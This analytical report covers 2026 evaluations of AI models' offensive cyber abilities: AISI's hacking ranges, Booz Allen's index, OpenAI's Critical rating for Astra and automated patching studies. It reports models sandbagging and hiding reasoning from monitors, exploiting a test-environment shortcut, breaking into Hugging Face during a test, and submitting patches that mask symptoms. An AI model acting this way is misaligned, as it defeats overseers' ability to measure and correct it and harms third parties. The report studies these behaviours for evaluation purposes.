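In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models.

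### What happens when nobody is watching

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI planted a route for it to find. In April, AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that testing on puzzles and passive, vulnerable systems is no longer enough, and calls for tests with active defenders.

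Defenders matter even against a model that makes no mistakes, because successful steps leave traces too. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, each with a probability *d* of leading defenders to notice the attacker and shut them out. If these chances are independent, a model that never fails for any other reason completes the attack with probability

(1 − *d*)^*n*

For a 32-step attack, this is 72% if *d* is 1%, 52% if *d* is 2% and 19% if *d* is 5%. A model that always finishes a range that nobody is monitoring might therefore fail most of the time against a competent security team. But nobody has measured *d* for these models on a company network, and it would depend on the defenders as much as on the model.

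The limited evidence suggests that *d* was high in the first half of 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC observed in March that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested models on ranges with some defences. It found that the models could get past certain protections on individual machines but left warning signs. They also missed less obvious ways in and struggled with long attacks after the first break-in, and their performance varied a great deal from one run to the next.

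A model has no incentive to be quiet in a test that doesn't penalize noise, so the noise it makes there is weak evidence of how quiet it could be. Both observations also predate GPT-6 Astra. Astra did no better than its predecessor on Irregular's short evasion tasks, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Zero Energy

AISI next built a hardened range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network divided into separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines. The agents' goal was to take control of the Windows systems in the research part, and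 AISI did not deliberately build in a route to it.

Both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the model's median cost. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

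There is no timed human attack on Zero Energy to compare the models with. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9 rightly objects that building a test is a different task from passing it. AISI says it cannot quantify how much harder this range is than "The Last Ones".

How the models succeeded may matter more than how long they took. They treated the network as a research problem, formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. The lack of a planted route may be part of the reason, because an agent that has one to follow has less need to do original research. But Sol failed on the same range, so having to look for a route was not enough by itself.

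| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | A company network | An industrial control system and the computers around it | A research company's network |
| Route to the goal | Planted, 32 steps | Planted, 7 steps | None planted |
| Where the agent starts | Inside | Inside | Meant to be outside, but had some internal access |
| Protections | Few | Few | Many standard ones, with gaps |
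| Who responds to an attack | Nobody | Nobody | Automated software only |
| First completion reported | April 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |

Zero Energy's hardening had some gaps. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines also had no patches from September onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The missing patches make the range less hardened but not unrealistic, since many real companies are at least that far behind. The setup error was more serious. The agents had no passwords, but AISI says they in effect started with a foothold. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

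The Zero Energy range was only slightly defended. Software on individual machines could block some attacks, but nobody, human or AI, investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. AISI had said in April that it planned ranges with endpoint detection, active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy lacked the last two. The result therefore doesn't show whether either Astra model could avoid detection or keep its access once somebody was looking for it.

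AISI still thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, because the models devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The lack of defenders doesn't weaken that conclusion, since OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't require any. The head start does weaken it somewhat, because an end-to-end attack would normally include gaining access, and the error made that easier than AISI had intended.

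Other features of the test probably made it harder. The agents had no internet access, which a real attacker could use to look things up. The network was also small and had no cloud services, staff to deceive or forgotten old machines, so it offered fewer ways in, though there was less of it to search. Zorz adds that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

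The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published the results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. The water company can reduce its exposure but may be unable to install a patch even within three days.

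### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy that sells security services, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it tested 18 American and Chinese models and rated them on its Cyber Weapon Index, which is the average of two scores. The first measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without the source code, both planted flaws in a small amount of code and unknown flaws in a large amount. The second measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an attack on a live Windows network, from looking around to taking control, with and without login details at the start.

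In the original August results, Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the attack, an average of 80. Booz Allen credited only Mythos with completing the whole attack. Four more models gained control of the network, another four moved between machines, and 17 of the 18 models got in. Booz Allen concluded that autonomous offensive cyber "has arrived".

Booz Allen took its results from the network's logs and ignored the models' own reports. This is a strength of the scoring, because models have reported passwords that did not work. Averaging the two scores is harder to defend. A model that scored 100 at finding flaws and zero at attacking a network would get 50, the same as a model that scored 50 at both, though the two would pose different dangers. A government deciding which safeguards to require would do better to look at the separate scores.

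Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, notes that only Mythos got credit for the whole attack, although the charts list five models as reaching the objective. Sanabria thinks full marks require a model to succeed reliably. In a second round of tests, less than a week after the first, GPT-6 Astra also got full marks. Three other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, succeeded only some of the time.

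Sanabria's main complaint is that Booz Allen doesn't say what the attacks cost. Even tens of thousands of dollars might deter criminals who have easier ways to make money. AISI's figures make this less of a concern, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved a hardened network for $168. Because the description of the method is unclear, Sanabria also assumes that no security controls or defenders acted to stop the models. Booz Allen's logs included those of an intrusion detection system, which records signs of attack, but the index gives points for progress and deducts none for setting off an alarm.

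Booz Allen also stands to gain from its conclusion. It recommends that the United States speed up both AI defence and AI attack and set binding deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure, and as a security contractor it could expect to win some of that work. This is a reason to be wary of its language, such as "weapon" and "overmatch", and of its forecast that every model will do extremely well on both tests within six months. It is a weaker reason to doubt the results, because they broadly agree with AISI's. Mythos and Astra lead in both sets of results, and AISI also found GLM-5.2 competent at the early stages of an attack but inconsistent later on.

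### Do undefended simulations overstate the danger?

Ranges without defenders may exaggerate what models could do to a real company. A bank's security team would investigate strange logins, cut off infected machines and change passwords during the attack. None of AISI's published range results come from tests with such a team, so they cannot show that a model would succeed against one.

The usual reply is that many organisations have no such team. Sanabria doubts that a model with a high score can hack any company it is pointed at, but concedes that most companies that attackers target and compromise run Microsoft systems on flat networks, where one machine can easily reach the others. Booz Allen's test network represents many of them. Sanabria adds that opportunistic attackers have little need for zero-days because flaws that are years old work well enough. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames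 "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit.

Attacks on real organisations support the reply. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, all of which exploited known weaknesses. According to Martin, the attackers ran their hacking frameworks on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC believes AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect basic security.

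This rise came at least five months after Mythos Preview first completed "The Last Ones". The delay suggests that success in the laboratory does not immediately lead to widespread crime, even against weak targets. Criminals first need a model they can use and software to run it with. The delay was also short enough that a government that waited for real attacks before acting would have had little time to prepare.

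Tests on a range without defenders are a reasonable guide to how many victims a model could claim, but a poor guide to the danger it poses to a particular bank or ministry with a good security team. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of companies have nobody who would respond to an attack in time, and that a model succeeds against 60% of those and 10% of the rest. It would then succeed against 45% of all companies (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1). If it could not break into any of the defended companies, the total would fall only to 42%. The danger to the bank or ministry, however, depends on the success rate against defended targets, which nobody has measured.

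"The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" don't test whether an agent can break into even a weak target, because the agent starts inside the network. Breaking in may not be much of a barrier where someone else has already done it. RAND observed one model save time and money by exploiting the progress a different model had made on the same target. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in could give the next attacker the same starting point AISI gives its agents.

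The most worrying targets are critical systems that are neither hardened nor defended. The NCSC warned in November that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. "Cooling Tower" resembles such an attack more closely than AISI's other two ranges do. It has no defenders, which is one of its more realistic features if the target is a small water company with nobody monitoring its pumps at night.

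## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial range "Cooling Tower" in April 2026, and a newer version completed it a month later, as Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. The April result was correct, but it applied only to the version AISI had tested, on a fixed token budget, and didn't prove that AI could not attack industrial systems. Developers face the same difficulty when they judge that a model is still below a threshold.

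### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but showing that it can't is much harder, because testers would have to try every prompt, scaffold, budget and target that an attacker might choose. OpenAI therefore describes its test results for Astra as a "lower bound" and warns that extra training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out abilities that neither it nor its outside testers saw. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, calls results on cyber ranges a "capability floor" for the same reason.

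More attempts help, but only up to a point. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate that testers cannot reject at the usual 95% confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and 100 failures with one of about 3%. A criminal who can test exploits in private might be satisfied with 3%. The formula also covers only further attempts under the same conditions, so it reveals nothing about an attacker with a better scaffold.

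How much a failure reveals depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability. Suppose testers begin by thinking there is an even chance that a model can break into hardened networks. If it can, their test will reveal this with probability *s*, and if it can't, it will certainly fail. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*)

This is 9% if *s* is 0.9, but 33% if *s* is 0.5. Testers rarely know *s*, because measuring it directly means running the test on models known to have the ability, and when a threshold is new, no model is known to have it.

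A developer can make a stronger case that a model is below a threshold by testing a step that an attacker could not do without. OpenAI did this for biological weapons. It believes that designing new biological material is one of the main obstacles to an unprecedented weapon, and Astra scored below the mark on all four of its current design tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to count as Critical in biology. The marks are provisional, so this conclusion is a judgement rather than a proof, but the approach is reasonable. It works less well for hacking, where few steps are indispensable. For example, an agent that can't write an exploit may get in with a stolen password instead.

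### What can mislead

The simplest way to underestimate a model is to test a version that refuses to answer. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI found that Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Astra lost many of its marks by refusing to answer, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. The true score is probably between the two, so this test alone can't show whether Astra knows as much as the experts. AISI avoided this problem in its hacking tests by switching off the cyber safeguards.

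Even a model that doesn't refuse or hold back can score below its full ability if testers give it too few tokens or a poor scaffold. In Lyptus's study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget fivefold more than tripled its time horizon. Scaffolds can make as much difference. IAPS notes that small models, some dating from late 2024, completed some cyber ranges once researchers added software to coordinate the attack. Drawing out a model's full ability takes time and skill, which a company preparing a release may be short of, while attackers have months after the release to find better methods.

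A model that saturates a test by scoring 100% might be barely good enough to do so or far more capable than the test requires. OpenAI retired both of its automated tests for the High level for this reason. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold, if passing the test is as hard as crossing the threshold, but it can't rule out higher capabilities.

Memorization can also make a high score misleading. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, compares Astra's 100% on ExploitBench with its 39.0% on a version rebuilt with recent flaws, and treats the gap as a measure of how exhausted the original test was. This probably reads too much into the gap, because the 100% counts the best of five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of successful takeovers. If 39% is the success rate of a single attempt, and every flaw is equally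 hard, five attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. The different scoring could therefore account for most of the gap, and memorization for only a little.

Grading errors can make a score too high or too low. Tests that counted a crash as a success inflated models' scores, while the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro lowered scores on that benchmark.

Shortcuts also distort scores. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. A grader that missed this would have overestimated their skill in biology.

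When a model takes a shortcut in a security test, the shortcut can be better evidence of its ability than its result on the task. The agents in July failed at ExploitGym's hardest tasks but broke into Hugging Face along the way, and a table of scores would show only the failure. Testers who discard every run that involved cheating may lose their best evidence of what a model can do.

The most troubling possibility is that a model recognises a test and holds back. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and oversight gaming for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Oversight gaming could include deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Astra was also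 less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which monitors check.

Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra could hide an ability but don't show that it did. Sandbagging casts no doubt on the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working exploit if the grader checks it. It does cast some doubt on OpenAI's conclusions that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in the ability to improve AI, because a model can pretend to lack an ability.

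### From High to "cannot rule out"

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Treating a model as High is a weaker claim than finding that it is High. OpenAI uses the same phrase for Astra in biology, where it explains that it is being cautious and that later studies might change its mind. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. Each of these releases came with stronger cyber safeguards than the last.

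OpenAI ran new internal evaluations of Astra in early August. On the evening of the 6th, it concluded from the results and its experts' assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI did not claim that Astra was Critical, but it treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to act. From then on, it no longer needed evidence of danger to justify tighter precautions and would instead have needed evidence that Astra was safe before relaxing them.

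A simple model shows when that is sensible. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm from leaving a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards, and *C* the cost of imposing them on a model that did not need them. The expected loss from doing nothing is *pH*, and the expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

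If missing a danger would be nine times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, the developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold passes 10%, even though the model is probably still below it. "Cannot rule out" is a practical way to state such a rule when nobody can calculate that probability, though OpenAI has not published how much doubt is enough.

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encrypted copies of the model. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model publicly two days later.

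### The argument for Critical

A model reaches Critical by meeting either of two conditions, one concerning zero-days and the other whole attacks. OpenAI did not say which one Astra had met. OpenAI's two expert-led tests, on a browser and an operating system, were designed with zero-days in mind, so the zero-day condition is easier to compare with the evidence phrase by phrase.

| Wording | Evidence that Astra meets it | What a sceptic could answer |
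|---|---|---|
| "functional" | Both exploits worked | Each worked once, so their reliability is unknown |
| "zero-day exploits" | The flaws were previously unknown | Little |
| "of all severity levels" | Astra took over both targets, and found lesser flaws elsewhere | The browser attack needs someone to open a file, and the other needs an account on the machine |
| "many" | Two targets in the expert-led tests, with zero-days in several other programs | OpenAI has not said how many targets it tried |
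| "hardened" | The browser's official release and a hardened version of the operating system | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used software that critical systems run on | No published test attacked a well-protected bank or power station |
| "without human intervention" | OpenAI reports none in the operating-system test | The browser attack needed one correction |

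The objection about severity is fairly easy to answer. In its account of Irregular's tests, OpenAI mentions a flaw in a widely used cloud database that let anyone read and change its data without logging in, and few flaws are more serious than that.

It is harder to judge whether Astra meets the "many" requirement. The browser and the operating system are only two targets, which is not many in ordinary English. Someone who thinks Astra qualifies could add the 10 targets it broke into on Sandbox Bench, the two zero-days in V8 and the ones that Irregular found, for a total of well over a dozen programs. But several of those programs were small components or ran without their normal protections, so they may not count as hardened critical systems. OpenAI also doesn't say how many targets Astra attempted, only that its experts supervised "several" long evaluations on targets "including" the browser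 and the operating system. Two successes in two tries would suggest that Astra could do the same to many similar programs, while two in ten would suggest that it sometimes gets lucky or that most targets are better protected.

Outsiders can't settle this from what OpenAI has published. Even its descriptions of the operating-system attack differ. The OpenAI announcement of 1 September says Astra combined several flaws to gain full control, while the system card of 3 September says it found several and used one. The difference doesn't change the classification, but outsiders can't check which version is right while the targets' names are secret. As IAPS observed in April, most assessments of AI's cybersecurity capabilities depend on developers' own reports.

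"Critical" may be the weakest fit of all if it means systems such as power stations, but OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios suggests a broader meaning. The list includes disruption of industrial controls, a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system, and an exploit that could spread by itself through widely used software. A browser or operating system with hundreds of millions of users fits the last scenario.

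### Irregular's result

Irregular concluded that the abilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI repeated this conclusion in the same system card where it declared Astra Critical for attacking hardened targets, so it evidently saw no contradiction.

The two findings can both be true. OpenAI's definition uses the word "hardened", which is less strict than "fully hardened". OpenAI's experts also gave Astra web access and its highest reasoning setting, whereas Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. A failure under one set of conditions does not cancel a success under another.

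Irregular's result is evidence against a broad reading of the finding. If Astra could easily break into many fully hardened systems, a specialist company with 226 real-world challenges should have seen it do so at least once. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of those targets were fully hardened, which Irregular has not published. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, but seven is too few to settle the matter.

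### Two ways to qualify

The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that Astra needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be Critical. If a reader is 60% confident that Astra meets each condition, and the two are independent, the reader should be 84% confident that it meets at least one (1 − 0.4²). The conditions are not independent, because a model that is good at finding zero-days is also better at carrying out whole attacks, so the right figure would be lower than 84%, but not below 60%.

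In September there was less evidence for the whole-attack condition. Astra had broken out of a browser when given only a goal, but taking over one computer is a small part of most operations. The long attacks in CyScenarioBench were closer to whole operations, though a 59% success rate there is weak evidence of ability against hardened targets. In December, AISI's Zero Energy result supplied most of the missing evidence, even though the agents had an accidental head start.

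The best argument against the decision is that a threshold loses its value if a company can interpret its wording to suit itself. A company that counts two targets as "many" when it wants to be cautious could count twenty as "few" when it wants to release a model. OpenAI's choice this time was cautious and costly, which makes it more believable, but it was not entirely against the company's interests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue. An official finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may help OpenAI sell it to defenders.

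On the published evidence, "cannot rule out" was clearly right on 7 August. "Meets the threshold" was defensible on 1 September, but it relied on a generous reading of "many". It has been much better supported since Zero Energy. The change of wording made less practical difference than it seems to, because most of the extra precautions had started in August.

### Restricting a model without a threshold

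Anthropic reached a similar result in April, although its policy contained no cyber threshold that could have required it. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected defenders. According to IAPS, the members are a few major technology companies, with extended access for more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits.

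This let Anthropic act on an obvious jump in ability without first deciding whether the model's targets were "many" or "hardened", but it reduced predictability, as it did later with Mythos 5.

In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic concludes that the model is below the biology threshold for new weapons, although this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For cyber, the card gives only comparisons. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, and slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic could report how doubtful its biology conclusion was because it had a threshold to measure against. No such threshold exists for hacking, so comparisons can show that a model has improved but not whether it has become too capable.

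Another question is whether to classify a model or the product built around it. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5. When its safeguards detect a cyber task, they pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Fable 5 might therefore fall below a threshold for products even though its underlying model would cross a threshold for models. Testing the model is safer, because anyone who stole it or got around the safeguards would have its full ability. Testing the product better shows what ordinary customers can do.

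### How the newest models rate

Constantin reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI had tested a version of the model before the launch, from 10 to 13 November, but published its supporting results about two weeks after the launch. Customers therefore had the model before the public could see the outside evidence for its rating.

Anthropic's newest models have no equivalent rating. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released, again without referring to a threshold. Unless Anthropic has added one since, Mythos 5.1's successor, Mythos 5.2, has no cyber threshold to cross. In the September system card, Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because incidents in cybersecurity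 evaluations had left it less certain how models behave.

Google sets an alert threshold for cyber below its Critical Capability Level, the point at which it requires its strictest measures. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Having a lower threshold is sensible because, if tests tend to understate what a model can do, a developer that waits for a model to reach the critical level will often notice too late. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, for some risks. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not apply to the newer Gemini 4, which could be on the other side of either the alert threshold or the critical level.

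### What a finding triggers, and for how long it helps

A Critical finding affects who can use a model and when. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Forlini reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the others. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the release was some weeks late, partly because the company had stopped training after the Hugging Face attack and partly because it spent extra time on safety. The finding therefore did not cause the whole delay.

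In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit with its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the normal safeguards also stop some legitimate work in the briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Hugging Face had already met this problem when responding to the July attack. Anthropic's models refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

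Open-weight models also limit how long any restriction can work. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can.

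The estimate implies that an open model with ability similar to Mythos Preview's will appear between August and November 2026, and one similar to GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. These dates are rough because AISI measured the gap using models from before the jump that Mythos Preview made in April, and it warned that open models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may have been slightly smaller than it measured.

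A few months is a short time for the organisations that most need the extra time. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. In most sectors, operators patched once a quarter or less often. If a restriction lasts four months, an operator that patches quarterly gets one round of updates, or two at most, before attackers have a comparable model. The restriction also helps only against attackers who need the newest models, and some of those behind the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks did not need them.

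Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to be careful about ruling a capability out. OpenAI can tighten Astra's safeguards if the model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed, and Anthropic can withdraw a model. AISI points out that once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Before release, its developer therefore has to allow for everything the tests might have missed, including what the model could do with better scaffolds and larger budgets in the future.

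## What reliable defensive work requires

A failed exploit does an attacker little harm if nobody notices it, but a defender's mistakes usually affect the systems that need protection. A model can therefore be reliable enough for a criminal to use but not for the company the criminal attacks. How reliable a defensive model has to be also depends on the task.

| Task | What counts as success | Cost of a false alarm or wrong action | Cost of a miss |
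|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A real flaw that an attacker could reach | An expert's time to check it | The flaw stays until someone else finds it |
| Judging reports | Serious flaws go to the front of the queue | A harmless bug delays a serious one | Someone dismisses a serious flaw |
| Patching | The flaw is gone and the program otherwise works as before | The program breaks or gains a new flaw | Everyone believes the flaw is gone when it isn't |
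| Detecting intrusions | Alarms for most intrusions and for little else | Analysts lose time, and then trust | The intruder carries on unnoticed |
| Responding | The intruder is out and the business keeps running | Staff or customers lose a working service | The intruder steals or encrypts data |

Finding vulnerabilities, assessing them and detecting attacks produce only conclusions, which do no harm until somebody acts on them. Patching a system or responding to an attack can do harm directly, because it changes a system that people are using.

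### Finding and fixing planted flaws

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, tested both finding and patching software flaws. Seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), and that a patch took 45 minutes on average.

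Those totals combine the successes of all seven systems, and language models were not responsible for all of them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. This one used no language model but had some advance information about where to look, and it triggered 34 of the 63 flaws. The competing systems found 22 that it missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to language models.

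DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, such as an input that triggers a flaw or a correct verdict on a report, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. This overestimates the cost of a single patch, because it includes the cost of searching for flaws and because several teams often fixed the same flaw.

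The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. In DARPA's count, the teams patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. They had done about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws, so those results were a poor guide to how well the systems would repair real flaws in C programs.

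The systems from the second- and third-placed teams, Trail of Bits and Theori, also stopped working partway through, so they scored almost nothing in the later rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only basic techniques but kept running would have finished in the top three. A company that relies on such a system would also need it to keep running, since intruders choose when to attack.

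### Patches that pass every test

A patch can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code and a simple agent made for security patches, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. For each planted flaw, they gave the agents an input that triggered it and asked for a fix. An automatic check tested whether the patched program still built, no longer failed on that input and passed its usual tests. Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%).

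Many of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often limited the number of repetitions instead of correcting the mistake that caused the loop. Other patches blocked one way of triggering a flaw but missed another. A patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, and another patch made a program gradually use up memory.

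Security patches from newer models still need checking. In 1Password's study, only about a quarter of these models' fixes were acceptable. The study used different tasks, so it can't show whether models have improved since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Checking the agents' work also costs more than running them. The two agents together used about $341 of language-model time, while the reviewers needed two person-weeks, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the total cost.

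Better automatic checks might make patches more reliable. Among the competing teams, the share of patches that were correct ranged from 23% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish, with the winner, Team Atlanta, at 84%. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, although Zhang and colleagues think it also had an easier mix of flaws. The scoring did little to discourage wrong answers. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points on a challenge, but a volunteer who received patches that were wrong that often would probably stop reading them.

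A mathematical proof can replace some of the checking, because it can cover every input of a given kind, while tests try only some of a program's possible inputs. A computer can verify each step of the proof. Human experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, which helps explain why most software has no such proof.

A proof covers only the property someone chose to state. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or establish who should have access to the data. Within those limits, a proof is much stronger evidence than passing tests, because it also covers the cases the tests left out.

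### What maintainers receive

In Project Glasswing, finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic gives partner companies access to its models, and it also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) recorded some of the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
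|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day, so the number of unpatched reports grew by about 18 a day. Both rates are approximate because Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and in November it stopped counting some duplicate reports.

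Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the delay in patching to a shortage of people to check reports and to write and release fixes. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. The company now publishes details of each flaw once the maintainer's deadline for fixing it has passed.

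In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the 217 fixes it counted in Anthropic's public ledger with the 37,966 possible flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) then presented 217 as the number of fixes Glasswing had produced.

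That comparison is unfair, because maintainers had heard about only 5,087 of the flaws and couldn't fix the rest. The dashboard's total of 629 patches is almost three times the ledger's, a mismatch VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had noticed in September. Neither number includes everything Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview.

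Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck treats more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first.

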